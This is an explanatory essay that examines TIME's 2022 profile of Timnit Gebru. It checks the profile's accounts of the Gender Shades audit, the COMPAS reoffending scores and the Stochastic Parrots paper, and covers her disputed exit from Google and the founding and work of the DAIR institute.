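# TIME's 2022 profile of Timnit Gebru and the founding of the DAIR institute

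## What the TIME article reports and how it was reported

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do, especially to people with no say in how companies build it. She grew up in Ethiopia in an Eritrean family, came to the United States as a refugee and trained at Stanford University. From 2018 until December 2020 she co-led Google's AI ethics team. She lost that job after a dispute over a research paper. Exactly a year later, on 2 December 2021, she launched the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In September 2026 she was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award.

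Billy Perrigo, a correspondent at TIME, interviewed Gebru over Zoom the day before DAIR's launch. TIME published his profile online on 18 January as *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) and in print the same month as *Bigger than Bias* (2022).

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how well or how harshly a system treats different groups of people. Perrigo writes that by 2022 most people who worked on AI, even at the big companies, accepted that their systems can absorb society's biases. Gebru wanted to get past the question of whether a given system is biased and ask who builds AI, who gains from it and who decides what it becomes.

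### The story as Perrigo tells it

Gebru was a teenager in Addis Ababa when war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea. She reached Massachusetts after what she calls a "miserable" experience of the American asylum system, and she says some teachers there tried to keep her out of advanced classes even though she was a strong student. Years later she called the police because someone had assaulted her friend, a Black woman, in a bar. The officers handcuffed the friend and later put her in a cell. Perrigo treats this as the moment that turned Gebru towards the ethics of technology.

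He then moves to her doctorate at Stanford, when Silicon Valley was investing heavily in machine learning, in which computers find patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by people. He skips her engineering career. Gebru already had degrees in electrical engineering and had worked at Apple on audio circuits and later on signal processing for the first iPad. Her doctoral research used the cars visible in Google Street View to estimate the income, race and voting patterns of American neighbourhoods. She also founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers, with her colleague Rediet Abebe. A reader of the profile would hardly guess that she had built this kind of technology before she turned to ethics.

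In 2017 she joined Microsoft, where she co-wrote a study of software that analyses faces. Google hired her the following year, while some of its employees were protesting against a Pentagon contract for drone software. She tells Perrigo that she did not expect to change the company's course but hoped to "carve out a small space" for people the field ignored. After about two years she had concluded that publishing papers achieved more than arguing with her superiors. One of those papers criticised large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. The dispute over it ended her time at Google. The article ends with DAIR and its first plans.

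Towards the end of the article, Perrigo writes that Gebru belongs to a school of thought that sees AI as the latest tool a wealthy few use to increase their wealth and reach further into private life. She had recently told European lawmakers that the best protection against unsafe AI was "curbing the power of the companies who develop it", and had asked them for stronger legal protection for tech workers. No experiment could settle this political argument, but it starts from the factual claim that AI systems already treat people unequally. TIME supports that claim with two studies that anyone can check.

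### The people behind the account

Perrigo, who had reporting help from Nik Popli, relies mostly on Gebru's own account and quotes her throughout. He also quotes two experts. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, calls the language-model paper "essentially canon" in the field of responsible AI. Meredith Whittaker, who resigned from Google in 2019 after helping to lead the protests over the Pentagon contract, says that Google's treatment of Gebru proved how threatening her work was. Both support Gebru, and Perrigo quotes nobody who thinks she is wrong about the technology. Google did not comment further for the story, so he presents its side through two emails from December 2020 and a summary of its earlier objections.

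That makes the profile good evidence of what Gebru believes and how she remembers events. It is much weaker evidence on anything in dispute, although Perrigo gives both versions of the most contested point, how she left Google. The chronology is also unclear in at least one place. Perrigo dates an unpublished essay by Gebru on the future of AI to shortly after a 2015 conference, but the passage reads as if the essay was prompted by an investigation that the news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016. Either she wrote the essay later than the passage suggests or something else prompted it. The discrepancy is minor, and of a kind to expect in a life story told from memory.

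### Gender Shades

Gebru was second author on the study from her Microsoft period. It was an audit, a test of a system by people who did not build it, using inputs chosen to reveal its errors. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* traces the project to 2016, when it was the focus of Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify faces as male or female. The standard collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another), so a system could score well on them and still fail on darker faces. The researchers therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa,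 Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the lower three types as "lighter" and the upper three as "darker". They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017.

| Share of faces misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
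|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they looked at South Africa alone. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have affected the results. South Africa's parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members, and its photographs are consistent. Every mistake that Microsoft's product made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

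TIME's account is right about the direction and rough size of the study's finding but somewhat wrong on the details. Perrigo writes that facial-recognition systems were almost perfect at "detecting" images of white people but not of people with darker skin, particularly Black women. The study tested how well systems classify gender, not detection, which is finding a face in a picture, or recognition, which is matching a face to a person. This matters because a false arrest, one of the harms Perrigo lists, comes from a bad match and not from a wrong guess about gender. Separate evidence on matching also supports the general concern. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms and found that, in one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

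The other discrepancy is about what caused the software's errors. Perrigo states that the data used to train the software contained many white men and very few Black women. Buolamwini and Gebru could not know that, because the companies did not specify their training data in their documentation. The lopsided datasets they measured were public test sets. They did suggest that the training data might have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that go along with darker skin. That is a reasonable guess, but Perrigo reports something like it as a finding.

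He also writes that the research "forced" IBM and Microsoft to update their data. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see how the companies had responded. All three companies in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between Microsoft's best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, but IBM's fell by only about half, from 34.4 points to 16.7. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

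Publicly naming the companies probably helped, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. This isn't proof, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how fast the unnamed companies were improving. The named companies may also have improved more on this sort of portrait than on faces in general. IBM and Microsoft implied that better data made the difference, but they didn't disclose what was in it.

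IBM's later handling of data is some of the better support for Gebru's larger thesis, because making its classifier fairer meant taking more from people who had no say. To fix the weakness the audit had exposed, the company assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this use. In June 2020, during the American protests over racial justice, IBM left the facial-recognition business altogether, while Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. By then the companies faced the question of whether the police should have these tools at all, which lower error rates would not have settled.

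### The reoffending scores

The other study, which Gebru says influenced her, is ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. It examined scores that estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime, which courts and jails use after an arrest. TIME describes it as an investigation into "predictive policing", but that term usually refers to software police use to decide where to patrol or whom to watch. The scores came from COMPAS, a product made by Northpointe. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Judges elsewhere saw them at sentencing, as Perrigo correctly says. A Wisconsin judge looked at the scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower, then threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said it would probably have been that length without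 COMPAS.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters used a public-records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then looked up who was arrested again within two years. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people, counting any score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9% of Black defendants had received such a score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 47.7% of white defendants had received a lower score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants.

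Perrigo reports these two disparities correctly but leaves out Northpointe's reply. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (now equivant) rejected the charge of racial bias outright, arguing that a high score meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own tables support this argument, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. The two sides also disagreed about which defendants to include in each calculation, and ProPublica defended its choices in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. That dispute is secondary, because both sets of figures can be true at once.

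Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one line of algebra. It needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labelled high risk.

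Call the size of the group 1. The reoffenders whom the score catches then make up p × (1 − FNR). If a fraction PPV of all the high-risk labels are correct, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one. Multiply the two to get the wrongly labelled people, divide by the 1 − p who did not reoffend, and the result is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the score works equally well for two groups in Northpointe's sense, with a PPV of 0.6, and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, an FNR of 0.35. If half of the first group reoffends, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.65, or 43%. If 40% of the second group reoffends, the first factor falls from 1 to 0.667 and the false positive rate is 29%. In the Broward data, the reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with equal PPVs some imbalance in the errors was unavoidable.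 The real gap was wider than in this example, partly because COMPAS missed fewer Black reoffenders than white ones, and a lower FNR raises the false positive rate.

Whether COMPAS was "dangerously biased", as TIME puts it, depends on which kind of equality one asks for, and that is an ethical choice. The disparity ProPublica found can still cause harm. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, some people who would never have reoffended are punished more harshly by mistake, and this happens more often in the group with the higher false positive rate. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and current charge explain only part of the gap. After Chouldechova adjusted for all of these among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times before. One could equalise the false positive rates and keep the PPVs equal,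 but the score would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova thought it preferable, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ a little, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group.

Perrigo also concludes from ProPublica's results that a system trained on data from an unequal society will project the inequality into the future. ProPublica did not and could not test this, because Northpointe withheld its specific calculations as proprietary. The reporters knew that the scores drew on 137 questions, none of them about race, and the company told them the basics of its formula, which included factors such as education and whether a defendant had a job. A limitation that Chouldechova raises about her own analysis supports Perrigo's point better. The data record arrests, and most crimes never lead to one. In 2015, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and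 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, the 51% and 39% are distorted, and so is every error rate calculated from them. A score could then pass Northpointe's test and still reflect unequal policing.

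## The language-model paper and Gebru's exit from Google

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models, which are software that generates text. Bender had not, so the two decided to write a paper together, according to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a long reconstruction in Wired. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major. Gebru brought in Margaret Mitchell, with whom she ran Google's Ethical AI team, and three others from that team.

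The published version lists only four names. One is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, adopted after Google ordered its employees' names removed from the paper.

### What the paper argues

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) ask whether language models can be too big. They drew on earlier findings and an argument about the nature of language, without running an experiment, and concluded that researchers should weigh the costs before building anything larger. According to TIME, they suggested that Big Tech put profits ahead of safety. The paper is milder than that. They mostly address fellow researchers and criticize the race for larger models and higher leaderboard scores.

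The paper takes its energy estimates from Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that developing one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure covered an automated search through many possible designs, not an ordinary training run. They estimated that a single training run of BERT, the language model Google had put into its search engine, used about as much energy as a flight across America.

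The 284-tonne figure was far too high. David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, recalculated it as 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Google had run the search on small stand-in models, with efficient chips and data centres, while Strubell's team had assumed full-size models and less efficient chips and data centres. But the correction appeared in April 2021, a month after the Stochastic Parrots paper, so Bender and Gebru could not have cited it. Patterson's team also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, emitted 552 tonnes, which is more than the mistaken figure.

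Bender and colleagues also warned that running a model might eventually use more energy than training it. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, a tiny amount, but total use is large. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours the year before, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected that to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this, but the concern about scale has held up better than the figure used to illustrate it.

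"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" questions whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be largely under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from powering ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi, their own language.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that each stage of producing training data, from writing the text to filtering it, favors people who already dominate public discussion. OpenAI assembled the data for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to pick out web pages resembling that earlier collection. Another large dataset, used to train a Google model, left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography and some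 hate speech, but also pages on which gay and transgender people write about themselves.

Bender and colleagues conclude from this that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the data than in the population, a line that TIME quotes. They cite a finding that GPT-2's training data included 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums, but they don't compare the share of such views in the text with their share among people. The evidence on who writes makes their conclusion plausible but doesn't measure the difference.

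The paper's remedy came from Gebru's earlier work. As an engineer at Apple, she had used data sheets that listed the properties of every electronic component, and at Microsoft she proposed the same for datasets. A company that collects data first and documents it later may end up with a collection too big for anyone to describe, which the paper calls "documentation debt". It recommends setting aside money for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. Following this rule would have meant giving up on models of GPT-3's size, at least for a while. TIME doesn't mention this proposal, which is the most demanding in the paper.

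### Repetition and meaning

TIME says the paper compared language models to parrots that were good at "repeating combinations of words from their training data". Bender and colleagues describe a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen in training, guided by probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning". TIME left out the point about meaning and made a stronger claim about how models produce text, since stitching sequences together, unlike repeating them, can produce combinations that nobody has written before.

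Models do sometimes repeat their training data. The paper cites researchers who extracted personal information from a model's training data and found larger models easier to attack. But given the mathematics of November 2026, repetition is not an accurate general description of what models do.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method that always finds it in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and without random choices. The best known method came extremely close. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that meets these requirements. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI, specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra,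 "entirely generated" the main ideas. The three men checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. The answer was not in the training data, because the problem was still open.

The model may have recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. On the same day Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of Valiant's conjecture, which says that one particular formula needs vastly more additions and multiplications than a closely related one. Both proofs finish with a method that Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". If "stitching" includes this, the word no longer describes a limitation, and "haphazardly" is wrong.

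In fairness, the paper was about systems trained only to predict text, and developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger segyges objects that people have always used the parrot argument against language models in general, and says it fails even for models trained only on prediction.

The claim about meaning, which goes back to a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, is harder to test. A language pairs forms, such as words and sentences, with meanings, and the training data contains only the forms. People in conversation have something to convey and some idea of what the other person knows. Bender and colleagues argue that a model has neither, because nothing in its training involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Its text seems coherent because readers can't help seeing an intention behind fluent language.

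A proof doesn't refute this, as the most famous of November's proofs shows. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained from the company's models. It was 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisation behind Lean and a partner declared "full confidence" in the proof, although people could barely read it. Because Lean checks only form, a defender of the paper could say that a machine has arranged symbols correctly and that humans will supply the meaning when they work out the ideas.

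That position is consistent, but if a system without meaning can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the absence of meaning tells us very little about what a system can do. Bender and colleagues did draw conclusions about ability. They wrote that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", but the range of those tasks has proved enormous. They also feared that the effort spent on such models was leading research astray.

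The claim holds up better as one about responsibility. A model can't answer for its statements as a person can, and better mathematics wouldn't change that. The paper's example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation's fluency hid the mistake, and nobody had vouched for the wording.

Bender has since gone further than the paper did. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that she said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Her claim is right if it means that predicting text doesn't guarantee truth, but it is false if taken literally, because random answers don't add up to a proof that passes Lean. Gebru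 discussed language models with the journalist Duran (2026) on 5 November, in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, and said that AI data centres aren't really necessary. Both women spoke before the Riemann and spanning-tree results. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who wrote about the spanning-tree method, gave his post on the Riemann proof the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and had to add a note because some readers missed the irony.

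### From the order to retract to the exit

None of this was in dispute in the autumn of 2020, when an academic who saw the submitted paper called it "middle of the road". Google's management had known about the paper for weeks. In October, Gebru mentioned it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it", and she also told the communications department.

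Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints two of the main documents in full, Gebru's email to colleagues and Dean's email to staff. The two that matter most for whether she resigned, the email with her conditions and Google's reply, are public only in quotations and summaries. Simonite relies largely on Gebru for the conversations in between.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru to a video meeting at about two and a half hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google names by Friday 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. On Thanksgiving, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that he had orders not to send her. By her recollection and her notes from the time, the objections included that the paper was too bleak and handled some topics "casually". On Friday she sent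 Kacholia six pages of questions and asked how she could revise the paper. This account of what people said in the meetings is Gebru's, but Dean confirms in his email that he and Kacholia made the decision. Google says it did not send her the list because managers feared she would spread the feedback around the company.

On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked for confirmation that Gebru had complied. By then Gebru was on a road trip, and she tweeted about "censorship and intimidation" of AI ethics researchers. The next day she sent two emails.

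In one email, Gebru gave Kacholia her conditions. She would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. Dean's summary is less sympathetic but substantially the same. He writes that she demanded the identity of everyone consulted and the exact feedback, and that without these she "would leave Google and work on an end date".

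The other email, an angry one, went to an internal list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and their allies. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held managers to account. She wrote that women had made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year and 39% of Bengio's, but that he had "zero incentive" to do better than anyone else. She said the order to retract the paper silenced "marginalized voices", and suggested that colleagues think about pressure from outside, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus. Dean later told staff that she had urged them to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). His summary was selective, because she wanted them to put that effort into making leaders accountable.

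Google replied on Wednesday 2 December. Kacholia wrote that the company could not agree to the conditions, that it accepted Gebru's resignation, and that the end of her employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She explained that parts of Gebru's email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager.

### Fired or resigned

Gebru learned of her departure when one of her staff wrote to ask whether she had resigned. Fabiani (2020), in *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?*, quotes her public answer, "I hadn't resigned."

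Google's position is that Gebru resigned. She named her conditions and said she would leave if the company refused them, and after refusing them it only brought the date forward. Gebru's position is that she had announced an intention to leave but had not handed in her notice. She meant to stay until her team was secure, and the date was still to be agreed. Google chose the date alone, cut off her account access and cited her conduct as a manager, which had nothing to do with her conditions and is the kind of reason employers give when they dismiss people.

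Both accounts fit the emails because the two sides barely disagree about what the emails said. They disagree about whether a conditional promise to leave later counts as a resignation now. Gebru raised the possibility of leaving, but Google decided that she would leave that day, so "fired" better describes how her job ended. The paper started the dispute, but the reason Google gave was the email to colleagues. The common shorthand that Google fired her for writing the paper, which Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) repeats, omits that email.

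Dean and Gebru do contradict each other on whether she followed the review rules. Dean wrote that the authors shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment and had alerted the public-relations and policy staff before writing it. In the two months that followed, she wrote, those staff sent her only requests for updates. Both accounts could be true if the paper circulated widely but entered the formal system late. Dean himself says that someone approved it for submission. He doesn't say in his email whether Google usually enforced the two-week rule, which is the important question.

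He objected on scientific grounds that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. The correction by Patterson's team, which included him, later showed that his objection had some merit on energy use. But missing references are an ordinary reason to revise a paper, and Gebru had asked how to revise it. The published version discusses ways to shrink models, though some of that material may have been added later, since its notes show that the authors were still checking sources in late January 2021. The conference accepted the paper.

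Simonite could not establish who had wanted the paper stopped, or why. One unnamed Google employee told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others, also unnamed, suspected a turf war with teams that worked more closely with the product divisions.

### Aftermath

By Friday morning, two days after Gebru's exit, more than 1,400 people had signed an open letter supporting her, including nearly 600 Google employees, Kahn (2020) reported in Fortune. Thousands eventually signed. On 9 December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into what had happened. In an email to staff, he wrote of accepting responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman "left Google unhappily", which left open whether she had resigned. Gebru objected that he had apologised for the consequences for the company and not for what it had done to her, Columbia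 Journalism Review reported. Her former team asked Pichai for an apology and for her reinstatement, but Google did not take her back.

Mitchell was the next to leave Google. She wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and sex discrimination. The dispute is mostly about Google's motive rather than whether she used the script. Bengio soon left for Apple.

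Google finished its internal review in early 2021. Dean wrote that he was sorry the company had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity", and announced that senior executives' performance reviews would now take progress on diversity into account, which partly met the call for accountability in Gebru's email. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's priorities. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Gebru had wanted to know who reviewed a paper and why, but nothing in Simonite's account suggests that the new rules would tell authors who their reviewers were.

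Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in a long internal email that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, published after Gebru left. He wrote that the changes played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology, and he likened them to "Big Brother stepping in". His complaint is some of the best evidence that the trouble went beyond Gebru's dispute with her managers.

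Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due in February 2027. It will give only her side, but it could add to the record if it includes the full email with her conditions.

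## The DAIR institute and the case for AI research outside the industry

Gebru left Google convinced that nobody should rely on AI companies to study the harm AI does. She argues that these companies decide which questions their researchers work on, and can block a paper they dislike and get rid of whoever wrote it. Researchers who leave for a university find the same companies funding much of the work there. Most of these claims are checkable, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

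### What companies can do to research

Gebru's own case shows that a company can order its researchers to withdraw a paper. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) provides some evidence on whether Google usually enforced its two-week review rule. It reprints the resignation letters of Alex Hanna, a sociologist on Gebru's old team, and Dylan Baker, an engineer there. Hanna cites an article in which the organisers of the Google Walkout, a 2018 staff protest, reported that nearly half of the papers in the system were approved within a day or less of the deadline. She adds that management never answered it. Hanna is not a neutral source and the figure is second-hand, but if it is right, Google held Gebru to a rule that it often ignored.

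Gebru worries about how corporate censorship affects research as a whole. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, she said that once a company censors papers, the ones that do come out are "more like propaganda". Her point would hold even if every published paper were accurate, because readers would never see the unfavourable results.

She also said that people who last inside a company may do so because they never touch anything it considers important. This is hard to test, because if Google dismisses a critic, that supports her claim, and if it keeps one, she can reply that the criticism was harmless. A fairer test is whether companies ever publish findings that seriously embarrass them, and at least one did in 2026.

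The best evidence that companies steer research towards some questions and away from others comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability, and compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly studied models before release, mainly how to test them and make them behave as intended, while their interest in problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues found little work from anyone on some risky uses, including health care and finance.

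This fits Gebru's argument, though it doesn't prove a motive. Some division of labour is natural, since companies have unreleased models and universities mostly don't. But companies also hold the records of how people use their products, and a division of labour can't explain why they publish so little from them.

The standard work on university funding is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla. It compares the technology companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The Abdallas went through the CVs of 135 professors working on AI at Stanford, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of these (58%) had received money from at least one of 14 large technology companies. The share was the same among the 33 who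 had written on AI ethics. When the Abdallas also counted past jobs, internships and similar links, 32 of those 33 had some financial tie to the industry.

The Abdallas did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, so their numbers don't show whether these ties influenced anyone, and a student internship is weak grounds for suspecting someone ten years later. But the numbers do show how hard it would have been to find an AI ethicist at these universities with no connection to the companies. Hanna raised the same concern about company funding in AlgorithmWatch's interview *Rethinking AI As Community Work* (2022).

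Google responded to the criticism in 2021 by promising to double its AI ethics staff. A year later, Tech Brew (2022) asked Google for a timeline and for changes in headcount and funding, and Google provided neither. Hanna, who had left Google by then, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Without the numbers, nobody outside the company could tell who was right, which fits Gebru's complaint.

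### How DAIR began

Before founding DAIR, Gebru told Bloomberg Businessweek that the calls to hold Big Tech accountable could not all come from inside it. The institute's launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), names four founding funders: the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. TIME puts the total at $3.7 million and says this funding model has "few ties" to Silicon Valley money. That is accurate, but there was at least one tie through the Kapor Center, whose founder, Mitch Kapor, made a fortune from the software company Lotus and later invested in start-ups, including Uber.

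DAIR began as a sponsored project of the nonprofit Code for Science and Society rather than as a separate legal entity. The nonprofit announced this on the day of the launch in *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*. In such arrangements, an established charity receives the grants and handles the administration so that a new group can start work at once. Two academics advised Gebru: Safiya Noble, who wrote a well-known book on racism in search engines, and Ciira wa Maina, a Kenyan engineer who uses sensors and machine learning to monitor wildlife and rivers.

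The word "distributed" in DAIR's name reflects Gebru's experience at Google. She told Stanford HAI that two weeks before her exit, she had hired a colleague from Morocco, who tried to interest people at the company in how the Moroccan government used social media to harass journalists and citizens, but nothing changed. She concluded that a few companies and universities, including Stanford, had power over people who could not influence them. DAIR's researchers therefore stay where they live instead of moving to California.

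Hanna was one of the first to join. She left Google on 2 February 2022 and became DAIR's director of research the next day. Baker followed at the end of that month. Some later accounts wrongly date both moves to February 2023, and *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025), published by RWJF, which funds DAIR, wrongly dates the institute's founding to 2020.

### What it has produced

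The project TIME singles out, on satellite images of South African townships, was further along than the article suggests. Perrigo describes it as future work for DAIR, but by launch day Raesetje Sefala, DAIR's first research fellow, had written it up with Gebru and three others as *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid in South Africa* (2021).

Under apartheid, the government forced Black South Africans to live in townships, and many townships are still easy to distinguish from the air from the wealthy suburbs next door. Official land-use data didn't show the difference because it put both in one category, formal residential areas. Sefala and her colleagues laid official land-use maps and the coordinates of individual buildings over satellite images taken between 2006 and 2017, then labelled every pixel as wealthy residential, non-wealthy residential, non-residential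 or vacant. Researchers can use the resulting 6,768 labelled images, which cover all nine provinces, to train a program to recognise each kind of area and compare the same place several years apart.

The project is a good example of low-cost research. Sefala and colleagues point out that labelling datasets a seventh the size had cost others more than $1 million. The work also needed local knowledge, because someone had to notice that the official category was the problem. Its practical effect is less certain. RWJF reports that the data identify vacant land in poorly served areas where the authorities could build homes, but it gives no example of anyone building there.

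DAIR also continued Gebru's earlier work on documentation. In a "datasheet", the makers of a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, and who will maintain it. According to TIME, DAIR wanted to make datasheets an industry-wide standard. The idea spread, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and data, encourages people to attach a similar "dataset card" to the datasets they upload. But the practice stayed voluntary, and the companies with the most influential models largely ignored it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built the training data, citing competition and safety.

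The Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR ran with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, appeared in July 2024. Data workers label training data for AI systems and remove violent or illegal material from social media. Academics usually interview such workers and write up the results themselves. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who leads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute, instead recruited 15 of them to investigate their own workplaces in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany. They chose the questions, interviewed colleagues and published their findings as essays, films, podcasts and comics. One of them, Fasica Gebrekidan, had moderated Facebook posts about the war in Tigray from an office in Nairobi. She described colleagues with lasting psychological problems, some of whom took drugs to get through the day.

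Workers will tell a colleague things they wouldn't tell a stranger or their employer, so the method probably finds abuses that a survey would miss. It can't show how common those abuses are, because the fifteen people a research team selected don't represent a workforce of millions, and workers with a grievance are more likely to take part. The inquiry is strong evidence of what kinds of harm occur, and no AI company had much reason to commission it.

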